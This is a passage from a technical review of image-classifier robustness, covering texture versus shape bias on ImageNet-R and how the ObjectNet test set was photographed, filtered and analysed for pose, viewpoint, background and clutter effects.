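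A network could use texture and still fail on renditions for some other reason. The most direct evidence on this point comes from *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025), which looks for *frequency shortcuts*, small sets of spatial frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse ones that carry the broad layout to fine ones that carry surface detail. Wang et al. sampled many subsets of these patterns, removed everything else from the training images, and kept the subsets that left the network's loss lowest. They repeated the search at finer and finer resolution, which left about 5% of the frequencies for each class. A class counted as having a shortcut if a network still recognised it from that 5%.

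Both convolutional networks and transformers had learned shortcuts on ImageNet, most of which corresponded to texture. In a comparison of classes with and without shortcuts, the shortcuts were associated with good accuracy on out-of-distribution images that keep most of their texture, but they hindered recognition on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The texture explanation predicts this reversal, which a general weakness in the networks would not produce.

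The classes being compared still differ in other ways. The mix of styles in ImageNet-R varies by class, so a class with a shortcut might also happen to appear in harder styles.

The results of Burgert and colleagues suggest another possible cause. If ResNet-50 relies on the shape of small parts, renditions would hurt its accuracy even if texture stayed the same. A cartoon eye is a dot or a circle, and an origami paw is a fold. These changes preserve the general outline, which people follow easily, but alter the local details the network has learned. ImageNet-R changes texture and local shape together, so its scores cannot separate their effects.

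### Does a stronger shape bias raise accuracy on ImageNet-R?

If texture bias caused the failures, networks with more shape bias should do better on renditions. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested this on 48 networks that shared the ResNet-50 design but were trained differently. Earlier comparisons often mixed designs, and design can affect both shape bias and accuracy. None of the 48 networks trained on images from outside ImageNet, which could have included renditions.

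Gavrikov and Keuper averaged each network's accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and stylised photographs into a "concepts" score and measured its rank correlation with shape bias. The results differed for networks that had undergone *adversarial training*, meaning training on images with tiny changes calculated to cause errors. Among the other networks, shape bias had a moderate positive correlation with the concepts score and no significant correlation with robustness to corruptions. Among the adversarially trained networks, the concepts score rose with shape bias until shape bias reached about 0.5, then fell. Across all the networks, higher shape bias correlated with lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

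Some individual networks show how loose the link is:

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 0.21 | 76.2% | 36.2% |
| Newer recipe from the torchvision library | 0.17 | 80.3% | 41.6% |
| Stylized-ImageNet only | 0.81 | 60.2% | 40.2% |
| Adversarial training, mild | 0.45 | 72.0% | 41.0% |
| Adversarial training, strong | 0.72 | 54.5% | 34.8% |
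| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 75.8% | 46.8% |

The ImageNet figures cover all 1,000 classes, so subtracting one column from the other does not give the robustness gap.

Training on Stylized-ImageNet nearly quadrupled the shape bias and added four points on ImageNet-R. The torchvision recipe added more than five points while slightly lowering the shape bias. A network trained on heavily distorted photographs (DeepAugment and AugMix) scored highest of all 48 on ImageNet-R, with a middling shape bias. Judging by these figures, a network can improve on renditions without a strong shape bias, and having one doesn't guarantee a large gain.

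Shape bias may still help. The Stylized-ImageNet network lost 16 points on ordinary photographs but still gained on ImageNet-R, so something in its training helped it considerably with renditions, and its general loss of accuracy probably hid part of the benefit. The cue-conflict score may also be a poor measure of how well a network uses shape, because it is a ratio. Kim and colleagues scored the use of each cue separately and found that ResNet-50s with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at using both shape and texture. This is consistent with networks gaining more from adding shape to the cues they already use than from giving up texture for it.

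Gavrikov and Keuper also examined other differences between networks and people. They measured how much accuracy a network keeps when images contain only coarse detail (low frequencies) or only fine detail (high frequencies). Among networks without adversarial training, accuracy on coarse detail correlated moderately with the concepts score. Surprisingly, some ability to use fine detail, which people can barely see, also went with better scores on everything except resistance to adversarial changes. The range of frequencies in which noise disrupts recognition was only weakly linked to the concepts score. They concluded that no single bias explains generalisation, even among networks of one design.

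### The rival account: the networks never saw renditions

Geirhos and colleagues set aside their results on silhouettes and edge drawings because neural networks often fail on images with unfamiliar statistics, whichever visual cues are missing. ImageNet contains so few renditions that a network may fail on an origami koala because it has seen almost no origami in training, which would explain the error without assuming a special reliance on texture.

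Some of the evidence for texture bias could equally be explained by familiarity. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet gets 16.4% top-5 accuracy on stylised photographs, and one trained on stylised photographs gets 79.0%. Training on stylised photographs teaches a network to use shape, but it also makes the network familiar with painted surfaces, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The comparison with people has the same problem, because adults have looked at drawings since childhood, and their skill with line drawings may owe as much to practice as to a preference for shape.

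Adversarial training offers a cleaner test, because its changes to photographs are too small to make them resemble drawings. In Gavrikov and Keuper's data, the network in the table with mild adversarial training scored 41.0% on ImageNet-R, against 35.8% for a control trained the same way without the adversarial changes. The adversarially trained network also had a higher shape bias, 0.45 against 0.21. A network can thus improve on renditions without training on them, apparently by depending less on fine surface detail. But the gain is only about five points, and the control's error rate is 64%. The lack of renditions in the training data may account for much of the remaining error, and models whose web-scale training data includes renditions do better on ImageNet-R.

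The two explanations, texture bias and the lack of renditions in the training set, are compatible. A network trained without renditions is never penalised for relying on texture, so their absence may be the cause of the texture bias. They lead to different predictions, however, about what happens when renditions are added. Training on paintings should also improve accuracy on untrained styles such as origami and embroidery if the network learns to use shape, but not if it only becomes familiar with paintings.

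## How ObjectNet was photographed

ImageNet-R could be collected online because people like to share pictures of drawings and toys, but hardly anyone shares a photograph of a chair lying on its side in a bathroom. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) argue in *ObjectNet* that this affects every dataset built from the web. Sites such as Flickr hold photographs that people wanted others to see, which leaves out many odd angles, unlikely rooms, dim lighting and partly hidden objects. Mayo, Lu and colleagues (2022) give the example of plates in *Growing ObjectNet*. Web photographs show them in kitchens rather than messy bedrooms, and almost never straight on at eye level. A classifier that depends on the kitchen and the usual angle will still score well on test images from the same sites.

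Research from outside the ObjectNet team supports the argument about angles. The psychologists Palmer, Rosch and Chase had found that people consistently rate some views of an object as better than others. For a horse, the best-rated view is from slightly off the side and the worst is from above. Mezuman and Weiss (2012), in *Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections*, searched Google Images for the twelve kinds of object in those experiments and sorted the results by view. For eleven of the twelve, the most common view online was the one people had preferred in the laboratory. For the horse, it was the view with the second-best rating. Mezuman and Weiss found similar preferences in ImageNet, even though its annotators were not told to favour any view. *Ultimate3D* (2026) describes ImageNet photographs with human-annotated poses as strongly biased toward frontal, eye-level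 views.

Torralba and Efros (2011) had already named this habit *capture bias* in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* and pointed out that different datasets might share it. If so, comparing one web dataset with another won't reveal it. ImageNetV2's pictures, for instance, came from Flickr, as did many of ImageNet's.

Barbu and colleagues paid people to take new photographs. As *controls*, they randomized the room, the camera angle and how the object was rotated, so that none of these could reveal the object's class.

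### One worker's photograph

Mechanical Turk workers photographed objects in their own homes for ObjectNet. Each worker scanned a QR code to move the task to a phone, where an app listed ten kinds of object. The worker picked one they had at hand or asked for ten more. The app offered a class less often the more photographs of it the team already had, because the most common household objects would have dominated the dataset if it had listed all classes equally often.

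The app describes the object in one to four words and shows no example, because a picture of a teapot would have nudged workers towards similar teapots. The team showed rough sketches only for forks and spoons, because workers disagreed about which side was which.

To explain how to turn the object without an example, the app displayed a rectangular box with two labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair. An object that looks the same all the way round, like a bottle, needed only one labelled direction, and a ball needed none. An animation turned the box from the object's usual position to the assigned one, and another showed where to hold the camera. In about a third of the tasks the app also showed a car turned the same way, which was safe because ObjectNet contains no cars.

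The worker carries the teapot to the assigned room and poses it. The box reappears on top of the live camera picture, and the worker lines the teapot up with it before taking the photograph. Barbu and colleagues found this overlay essential because workers couldn't reliably remember a rotation. The researchers gave no advice on keeping an object in an awkward position, so some workers propped it up and others held it. Finally, the app asks whether the picture shows the right kind of object and whether it is too blurry.

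Workers spent about a minute and a half on each photograph and earned an average of ten dollars an hour, or roughly 25 cents a photograph. MIT News (2019), in *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world's best computer vision models*, reported that the team spent three years on the idea and the app, and another year collecting pictures.

### Rooms, viewpoints and rotations

The app chose among four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom and bathroom), three viewpoints (from above, at 45 degrees and from the side) and 50 rotations. In web photographs a kitchen makes "plate" much more likely than "pillow". The app instead gave every class the same chance of every room:

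$$P(\text{kitchen} \mid \text{plate}) = P(\text{kitchen} \mid \text{pillow}) = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

Under this rule, recognising the kitchen does not help a model identify the object in it. Neither does recognising the viewpoint, or the object's pose if it has distinguishable sides.

The poses are the least exact of the three. The team spread the 50 rotations evenly over a sphere, then moved those close to the equator or the poles exactly onto them. Workers could match an assigned rotation to within about 20 degrees, depending on the axis. The team didn't show them a picture of the object, which would have helped, because it preferred some imprecision to a bias towards particular versions of an object, such as certain teapots. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, suggested using the phone's augmented-reality software to measure poses more accurately (NeurIPS, 2019).

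Four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 rotations make 600 combinations, and ObjectNet has about 160 photographs per class. Most combinations therefore never occur for a given class. A researcher can compare all the bathroom photographs with all the kitchen ones, but there are too few photographs to tell whether upside-down teapots are especially hard to recognize in bathrooms.

The reviewers also questioned the aim of the test. Plates are more common in kitchens, so a model that uses the room to identify a plate is often using good evidence. In a reply also published by NeurIPS, Barbu and colleagues agreed that such cues raise average performance, but argued that relying on them is dangerous where unusual situations matter most, as in robotics and driving. That is a good reason to want the test, but ObjectNet is still not a sample of ordinary life, because plates in real homes are not spread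 evenly across four rooms. An ObjectNet score estimates how well a model does when the usual cues carry no information, and the model's average accuracy in real homes could well be higher.

The team decided against computer graphics, even though it would have given them exact control over every pose. They did so because models do well on rendered images even without the usual cues, and because a graphics library has only a few of the many shapes a chair can have.

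### Why half the photographs went

The team collected 95,824 images from 5,982 workers, about sixteen from each, and kept 50,000, the same number as in ImageNet's validation set. They checked every image by hand.

The most common fault, found in 23% of images, was that workers who didn't own the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. Barbu and colleagues removed these images because models recognize them very easily, probably since most show web photographs with the usual poses and settings. A better reason to remove them is that they broke the instructions.

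Another 20% came from centralised workplaces that employ people to do Mechanical Turk tasks. Many workers there would have used the same rooms, and the team wanted to avoid repeated backgrounds. About 10% showed the wrong room or, much more rarely, a face or other private information. Some images had more than one fault. MIT News reports that some workers tried to help by labelling their objects or placing them on white backgrounds, although the task called for unusual photographs.

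Otherwise, the checkers were told to reject an image only if it clearly broke the rules. Strict checking would have favoured pictures that people recognise at a glance. In ImageNetV2, the images that workers accepted most readily were also the easiest for models, so the lenient checking probably made ObjectNet harder than a more conventional procedure would have.

Lenient checking can also let in wrong labels. The team argues that workers tended to do almost every task correctly or almost every task wrongly, so a baffling picture from a reliable worker most likely shows the right object. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, checked the images in the classes shared with ImageNet and found some wrong labels, including a pillow, a skirt and a tray. Volkov and colleagues estimate that 2.3% of the labels in those classes are wrong, which suggests that such cases are uncommon.

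### From 420 household objects to 113 shared classes

The team began with 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 because workers could not easily move them (beds), could not handle them safely (fire alarms), or did not agree on what they were (armbands), or because the objects raised concerns about privacy or harm to living things. They dropped another 52, such as golf clubs, because too few people owned them. That left 313 classes, from air fresheners to Ziploc bags.

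Only 113 of ObjectNet's classes match classes in ImageNet. According to Borji, they contain 18,574 images, with 55 to 284 per class. The remaining 31,426 images, 63% of the dataset, show objects such as spoons that an ordinary ImageNet classifier has no label for. Researchers therefore score ImageNet models only on the 18,574 matching images. The others are useful for testing models that can choose from any list of class names.

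ObjectNet's class list also limits comparisons with ImageNet-R. More than half of ImageNet-R's classes are animals, and ObjectNet has none, so a model that scores higher on one test may just be better at recognizing that test's subjects.

### A test set with no training set

Most datasets are split into a training set and a test set. Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet only as a test set, because images gathered together share traces that large models can detect and people cannot see. Torralba and Efros showed how strong such traces can be by training a simple classifier to guess which of twelve datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for random guessing. When shown only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, it was still right 61% of the time, against 20% by chance.

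ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids training on part of the images and testing on the rest. The terms, reproduced on Hugging Face's *ObjectNet* page, make the images free for research and commercial use, but nobody may use them to tune the parameters of any model.

Barbu and colleagues once broke their own rule against training on ObjectNet, to test whether the dataset was hard merely because its pictures looked unfamiliar. They took a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, a deeper version of ResNet-50, and retrained its last layer on ObjectNet photographs of the classes the two datasets share.

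| ObjectNet photographs per class used for retraining | Top-1 accuracy on the shared classes |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| 8 | 39% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 64 | 50% |

In an earlier survey of eleven other datasets, eight images per class had added about 37 points on average. Barbu and colleagues concluded that ObjectNet's difficulty comes from its controls and not from superficial features of the pictures. The results fit that conclusion, but the experiment retrained only the last layer, which converts the network's internal features into class scores. Those features stayed as ImageNet training had made them, so the experiment cannot show how much a network would gain if all its layers were trained on tilted and misplaced objects.

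The licence also does not stop a researcher from trying fifty models and publishing the one with the best ObjectNet score. This tunes no parameters on the images but still uses them to choose a model. The team answered that the app made it feasible to collect a new ObjectNet regularly. A public contest went further by hiding the images from entrants, who received only the list of classes and uploaded their models to be run on IBM's servers (IBM, 2020).

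### The red border

Every ObjectNet image has a thin red border, and the licence requires anyone who posts an image online to keep the border. The team worried that test images would leak into training sets. Researchers had already found that Caltech-UCSD Birds, a popular set of bird photographs, overlapped with ImageNet, which cast doubt on some published results. The border lets people who build training sets spot an ObjectNet image, and a reverse image search will identify the test set it belongs to.

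The ObjectNet paper and licence describe the border around each image as one pixel wide. In the files it is two pixels wide, as Hugging Face notes, and the ObjectNet contest's documentation describes code that crops two pixels. Researchers have to remove the border before testing a model.

The border, which cropping removes, helps only if people who repost the images keep it and people who collect training data look for it. It also marks only the ObjectNet images, so it doesn't keep other photographs of overturned chairs out of a training set.

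### Whether people can still name the objects

In the team's first trial, seven people wrote down what they saw in ObjectNet images and were correct about 95% of the time. The images they consistently got wrong showed unusual examples of a class, or views that hid most of the object's shape. Seven people is a small sample. Borji also published dozens of images that he considered hard for anyone to recognize, including printers in dim light and a pet-food container recognizable only by its label.

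A larger experiment supports the team's view. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) showed people nearly 5,000 images, about half from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet. Each image appeared for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, and people then chose its class from 50 options. The researchers measured how long an image had to stay on screen before most people recognised it, and found about the same mixture of easy and hard images in both datasets.

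However, the researchers had cropped each picture around the object, removing most of the room, and had chosen 50 classes that are easy to tell apart. The experiment is therefore good evidence that unusual poses and viewpoints make objects only slightly harder for people to recognize. It does not show how much harder people find whole ObjectNet scenes, which are what models usually receive.

### What the team did not control

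All the objects are indoor things that a person can pick up or move, and none is very large, very small, fragile, dangerous or fixed to a wall. ObjectNet so does not test, for example, whether a model recognises a bus from an odd angle. Workers could not cut or paint the objects.

Some links between an object's class and its appearance survived the random assignment. Some classes tend to have certain colours. Workers held objects whose shapes were hard to balance, so a hand in the picture can be a clue to the class, as Barbu and colleagues conceded to a reviewer. Pose also remains partly tied to class, because a mug is easier to turn upside down than a floor lamp. Clothes and other soft things have a front and a top, but the app could not specify how to fold them. Rejecting nearly half the images may have further disturbed the balance of the random assignment.

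Like the photographs it was meant to replace, ObjectNet's images mostly show the object near the middle of the picture. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) calls people's tendency to centre their subject photographer bias. Barbu and colleagues wanted the images to be easy in every respect except the three they had randomised.

Accounts differ on how cluttered ObjectNet's photographs are. The ObjectNet paper describes the objects as rarely hidden and many of the backgrounds as fairly clear, although workers received no instructions about tidiness or where in the room to put the object. Borji thought the scenes were more cluttered than ImageNet's, with more objects in view and hands often covering part of the target, though he did not count them. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images and ran six networks on the boxes alone. Their accuracy was about 20 to 30 points higher than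 on whole images. Clutter probably explains part of that gain, but cropping also makes the object larger and removes the unexpected room, so the figure overstates the effect of clutter.

ImageNet and ObjectNet differ in cameras, lighting and objects as well as in pose, viewpoint and background. Many of the workers who took ObjectNet's photographs lived outside the United States, and their photographs include ripe oranges that are green. The total drop in accuracy between the two datasets combines the effects of all these differences. Comparisons within ObjectNet are easier to interpret, because the team recorded the randomly assigned room, viewpoint and rotation for every photograph. If a model is less accurate on teapots in bathrooms than on teapots in other rooms, the teapots themselves are unlikely to be the reason, but the bathrooms' lighting or clutter could be.

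## Why unusual poses, viewpoints and backgrounds are hard

Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained classifiers on ObjectNet, each among the best of its year: AlexNet (2012), VGG-19, ResNet-152, Inception-v4, NASNet-A (2018) and PNASNet-5L (2018). On the 113 classes the datasets share, each model's top-1 and top-5 accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The choice of classes explains little of this drop, since the models were only slightly less accurate on ImageNet's photographs of those classes than on ImageNet as a whole. Newer models did better on both datasets, but the gap showed no sign of closing.

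The drop in accuracy was very uneven across classes. ResNet-152 got 29% of the photographs right overall, but it recognised 60 to 80% of the plungers, safety pins and drills and fewer than 5% of the French presses, pitchers and plates. The team attributed most of the drop to its three controls, although ObjectNet's photographs differ from ImageNet's in other ways too.

### The breakdown by room, viewpoint and rotation

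Because the app had recorded the assigned room, viewpoint and rotation of every photograph, Barbu and colleagues could compute ResNet-152's accuracy under each condition. They sorted each class's conditions from highest accuracy to lowest before averaging across classes, so the first bar in their chart for backgrounds is the average accuracy in each class's best room. A plain average over classes would hide the effect of the room, because the best room for a plate may be the worst for a pillow. The best and worst conditions differed by about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. The team reasoned that a model unaffected by these conditions would have produced roughly level bars.

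That reasoning does not account for chance. If someone tosses four fair coins 41 times each and ranks them by number of heads, the first coin will nearly always have more heads than the last. Sorting a class's four rooms by accuracy has the same effect, and averaging over 113 classes does not remove it, because the room that happened to score highest comes first in every class.

A short calculation, which is not in the ObjectNet paper, gives the size of the effect. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a class is $p$ under every condition, and the class has $n$ photographs spread evenly over $c$ conditions. The expected difference between the best and worst observed accuracy is then roughly

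$$\text{gap from chance} \approx d_c \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n/c}},$$

where $d_c$ is the average distance between the largest and smallest of $c$ random draws from a standard normal distribution (1.69 for three draws, 2.06 for four). The shared classes have 164 photographs on average, and ResNet-152's accuracy is close to 30%. For the four rooms this gives $2.06\sqrt{0.21/41} \approx 0.147$, and for the three viewpoints $1.69\sqrt{0.21/54.7} \approx 0.105$.

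| Control | Photographs per class in each condition | Gap reported for ResNet-152 | Gap expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background (4 rooms) | 41 | about 15 points | 14.7 points |
| Viewpoint (3) | 55 | about 15 points | 10.5 points |
| Rotation (50) | 3 | about 20 points | over 60 points |

The reported gap for background is about what a model with no sensitivity to rooms would produce. The 15-point gap for viewpoint is larger than the 10.5 points that chance predicts. The squares of random and real variation roughly add, so a real difference of about $\sqrt{15^2 - 10.5^2} \approx 11$ points between a class's best and worst viewpoint would account for the gap. Rotation is harder to interpret. With three photographs per rotation, the best of the 50 rotations would almost always score at least two out of three by chance, while many others would score zero, so the 20-point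 figure must come from a coarser grouping of rotations.

The calculation is rough. Chance produces smaller gaps for classes that a model nearly always gets wrong (about 7 points across rooms at 5% accuracy) and larger ones for small classes and unevenly filled rooms. The paper also gives its gaps as round numbers, and if the background gap were really 17 points, a true difference of 8 or 9 points would be possible. The breakdown is therefore no evidence that rooms matter, but it doesn't show that they are irrelevant.

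The same problem also affects the team's claim that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet levels when only the better-performing conditions are kept. Each class has twelve combinations of room and viewpoint, with about fourteen photographs in each. Picking the best combination after seeing the results would raise a 30% accuracy to about 50% by luck alone. A fairer analysis would use half of each class's photographs to find its best and worst rooms and the other half to measure the difference in accuracy between them. The team released the condition labels, so anyone can run this analysis.

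### What retraining the last layer can show

The team's second argument for the controls was that accuracy improved slowly with fine-tuning. Retraining ResNet-152's last layer on up to 64 ObjectNet photographs per class raised its accuracy on the shared classes only from 29% to 50%. On all 313 classes, most of them new to the network, accuracy was only 23% with 8 photographs per class, 28% with 16 and 31% with 64.

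The experiment does rule out one explanation, that phone cameras and dim rooms moved the features of every ObjectNet photograph by the same amount. The last layer gives class $k$ the score $s_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$, where $h(x)$ is the list of features that the earlier layers compute from the image, and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are numbers learned for that class. If the features of every photograph moved by the same amount $v$, changing each $b_k$ to $b_k - w_k \cdot v$ would restore the original scores exactly, and a few photographs per class should be enough to learn that change. Accuracy was still only 50% after training on 64 photographs per class, so the features must change in ways that differ from one photograph to the next.

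Random poses would have that effect, but so would random clutter, and the experiment does not separate the two. The comparison with other datasets is also weaker evidence than it appears. The earlier survey's average gain of 37 points was apparently measured starting from one image per class. ResNet-152 had already trained on about 1,300 ImageNet photographs of each shared class, so it had less to gain from eight more. The result on all 313 classes is closer to the survey's conditions, and its low figures support the team's view better.

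### Clutter and framing

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, argued that the drop might come merely from testing models on crowded scenes after training them mostly on pictures of single objects. Cropping to the object raised his scores by 20 to 30 points, but the cropped scores were only 10 to 15 points above the published ones, because his whole-photograph scores were lower than those Barbu and colleagues reported for ObjectNet. He suspected that they had averaged predictions over several altered copies of each image, which he did not do.

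Cropping helped most visibly with bananas, where accuracy rose from 27% to 70%. Safety pins were the easiest class for almost every model, with or without cropping. Borji noticed that these photographs usually show a single pin held up to the camera, so the workers had in effect already cropped them. Even if cropping added 30 points to the best published score, Borji's most generous assumption, accuracy would still be at least 15 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

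Crowded scenes are harder to classify than cropped objects, even for a network trained on such scenes. Borji took ten classes from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and fine-tuned one small ResNet on whole images, a second on images cropped to the object's bounding box and a third on objects cut out along their outlines. Each network was tested on the kind of image it had trained on, so there was no distribution shift. They scored 66.9%, 78.0% and 80.3%. With 300 test images, the difference between the last two scores could be due to chance, but the 11-point gap between whole images and boxes is probably real. Part of ObjectNet's difficulty might therefore remain even if the training photographs were just as crowded.

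Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, tested the effect of framing without drawing boxes around objects. They made 324 versions of each image by resizing it to 36 sizes and cropping around nine points, and counted the image as solved if a model got any version right. That is so lenient that random guessing among 113 classes would solve nearly every image. Under this rule, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 36% to 77% on ObjectNet and from 76% to 97% on ImageNet. The remaining failures, 23% of ObjectNet images and 3% of ImageNet images, are hard to explain by framing.

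The same experiment showed that ObjectNet is biased towards the centre of the image. Models could correctly classify up to 23 percentage points more ObjectNet images from crops around the middle than from crops around another position. In ImageNet the difference was no more than about 5 points. *ImageNet-Hard* attributes this to the tall shape of phone pictures, in which a crop away from the centre often catches floor or wall. *Corner Cases* (2025) points to photographers' habit of centring the subject, but that habit also shaped ImageNet, so it doesn't explain why ObjectNet's bias is larger. Whatever the cause, a model can score higher on ObjectNet by zooming in on the centre, without getting better at recognising tilted objects. Enlarging the middle of each picture raised the scores of the ImageNet-trained networks that Taesiri and colleagues tested.

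An *object detector*, a model that finds and names every object in a scene, should cope better with clutter. In *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, Borji (2022) tested two detectors trained on COCO on 5,875 ObjectNet photographs. Average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms, fell from 51.2 on COCO to 23.9 for EfficientDet and from 49.1 to 20.3 for DetectoRS. This suggests that clutter isn't the whole problem. But the test is too harsh, because Borji marked only one object per photograph, so a detector could be penalised for correctly finding a second.

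### Backgrounds on their own

ObjectNet changes everything at once, so cleaner evidence about a single factor has to come from images in which researchers changed only that factor.

Consider first why an unexpected room should mislead a classifier at all. Take an idealised classifier that weighs an object's appearance $o$ and its background $b$ as separate pieces of evidence, and suppose plates and pillows are equally common. Its odds are

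$$\frac{P(\text{plate} \mid o, b)}{P(\text{pillow} \mid o, b)} = \frac{P(o \mid \text{plate})}{P(o \mid \text{pillow})} \times \frac{P(b \mid \text{plate})}{P(b \mid \text{pillow})}.$$

An unexpected background does the most harm when the object itself is hard to make out, which is more common with unusual poses. Suppose a white shape seen at an odd angle is three times as likely to be a plate as a pillow, but in web photographs bedrooms are ten times as common around pillows as around plates. If the shape appears in a bedroom, the odds of plate to pillow are 0.3, so a classifier trained on those photographs predicts "pillow". In ObjectNet the bedroom should favour neither object, but the classifier still applies the tenfold factor it learned. If the plate were in full view and its appearance favoured "plate" by a hundred to one, the bedroom would not change the prediction.

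In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much networks depend on backgrounds. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. In one version the background came from a picture of the same class, and in the other from a picture of a random class. Cutting and pasting damages the images in both versions equally, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background.

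| Test images | ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background alone, object covered up | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The misleading background lowered accuracy by 6 points for the fully trained ResNet-50 and by 6 to 14 points across the five ImageNet-trained networks. Pasting alone lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by another 14 points, and without the same-class version this loss would have looked like an effect of the backgrounds. Networks trained on only the nine classes lost 13 to 22 points. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why these networks depended more on backgrounds, and found no sign that the smaller number of classes or images was responsible. More accurate networks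 tended to lose less. The worst case was much worse than the average, since for 87.5% of the objects the group could find some background that made a network name the background's class.

A loss of 6 to 14 points is much smaller than the 40 to 45 points lost on ObjectNet, but the figures don't transfer directly. Seven of the nine classes are animals, which ObjectNet lacks, and telling a plate from a tray may depend more on the surroundings than telling a dog from a fish. But ObjectNet's backgrounds are all rooms in a home, which look more alike than a reef and a road. Together with the chance calculation, this evidence suggests that unexpected rooms explain a minor part of the drop.

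Another common control is to replace the background with a blank one, but a particular blank colour may suit some classes better than others. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) therefore places each cut-out object on black, on white and on random noise. It reports that recognition declines steadily with semantic distance.

### Poses on their own

A photograph shows an object from one viewpoint. Turning the object reveals some surfaces, hides others and changes how the visible parts are arranged. Flipping or rotating the image during training cannot reveal the underside of a chair photographed from the front. Web photographs tend to show objects from a few standard views, so they seldom include the missing side.

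*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of pose using detailed 3D models of 30 ImageNet objects found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights, rendered on plain grey. Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, classified 83% of the upright renders correctly, slightly better than its score on real ImageNet photographs, so the renders themselves were not the obstacle. With objects in random poses, its accuracy for the median object was only 3%. Turning an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could change a correct answer to a wrong one. Almost all the poses found to fool Inception-v3 also fooled AlexNet and ResNet-50.

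The 3% figure overstates the effect of rotation, because the random poses also changed the object's position and distance from the camera, and the correct answers came mostly from close-up views. Rotation still seems to matter, since the network did far better on ball-like objects, which look the same from every side. Adding misclassified poses to the training images did not help much with other objects of the same class. The network apparently learned particular views of particular objects, such as buses, without learning how rotation changes their appearance.

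In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) rendered 17 objects that ResNet-50 recognised over 90% of the time when upright. They rotated each object around one axis at a time, keeping its size and position fixed, and tested 38 networks on the images. Accuracy fell by 29.5 points on average. The smallest drop was 14.5 points, for a large network pretrained on 300 million images, and the largest was 45.5. All the networks did worst when the object was turned 90 degrees out of the plane of the picture, which often leaves one end pointing at the camera. Most found rotation within the plane only slightly easier, even though it hides no part of the object.

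Abbas and Deny also turned the background, and the results make pose and background harder to study separately. The weaker networks did better when only the object turned, which suggests that they were using the background to identify it. The best networks did better when both turned together or when there was no natural background. The researchers think that the mismatch between a tilted object and an upright scene lowered these networks' accuracy. Better networks may therefore depend less on backgrounds but still lose accuracy when an object doesn't fit its surroundings, as in many ObjectNet photographs.

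The networks lost less accuracy on real objects. CO3D is a collection of videos that workers made by walking around everyday objects. On frames from ten of its classes, the networks lost an average of only 5.2 points compared with ImageNetV2 photographs of the same classes. The workers moved the camera but left the objects standing as usual, which may explain why the loss was about 5 points here and 30 in the other experiment. If so, moving the camera around an upright chair reduces accuracy much less than tipping the chair over. This inference is tentative because the two experiments also used different images and classes.

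Experiments with edited and rendered images may also understate how hard unusual poses and backgrounds are in real photographs. Mayo and colleagues, in their plans for extending ObjectNet, report that models adapted fairly easily to objects partly hidden by artificial means, but not to real objects hidden behind other real objects. The same may be true of pasted backgrounds and rendered poses.

### Why the losses multiply

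None of the single-factor losses reaches 40 to 45 points on average, but ObjectNet applies its changes together. Abbas and Deny tested such a combination by turning objects around all three axes and changing their size as well. For most networks a simple rule predicted the result:

$$a_{\text{turned and resized}} \approx a_{\text{turned}} \times a_{\text{resized}},$$

where each $a$ is the accuracy under that change. This is what one would see if each change caused errors independently, so that the network had to survive both. Losses from upright accuracy ranged from 24.5 to 78.2 points.

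If the rule extends to ObjectNet, no single factor needs to be severe to explain the drop in accuracy. Four independent changes that each leave 80% of the answers correct would together leave only 41%. The rule also means that the drop can't be divided into separate shares for pose and clutter, because the effect of each change depends on which others are present. Removing one of the four changes would raise accuracy by 10 points, from 41% to 51%, while the same change on its own would lower it by 20. Borji's gain from cropping has the same limitation, since it measures the effect of clutter when the object is already in an odd pose. The rule is untested for real rooms and real clutter, and the idealised classifier suggests that an odd pose and an unexpected room may together lower accuracy more than the rule predicts.

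### How well people do

The main evidence that the objects in these photographs are recognisable is that seven human annotators named about 95% of them correctly. As Borji pointed out, the annotators had an easier task than the models. They listed the objects in the scene, so someone who listed a lamp, a bed and a remote control would be right if the label was any of the three, whereas a model's top-1 score allows only one answer. Top-5 accuracy is a closer comparison, and the models lost 40 to 45 points on that measure too.

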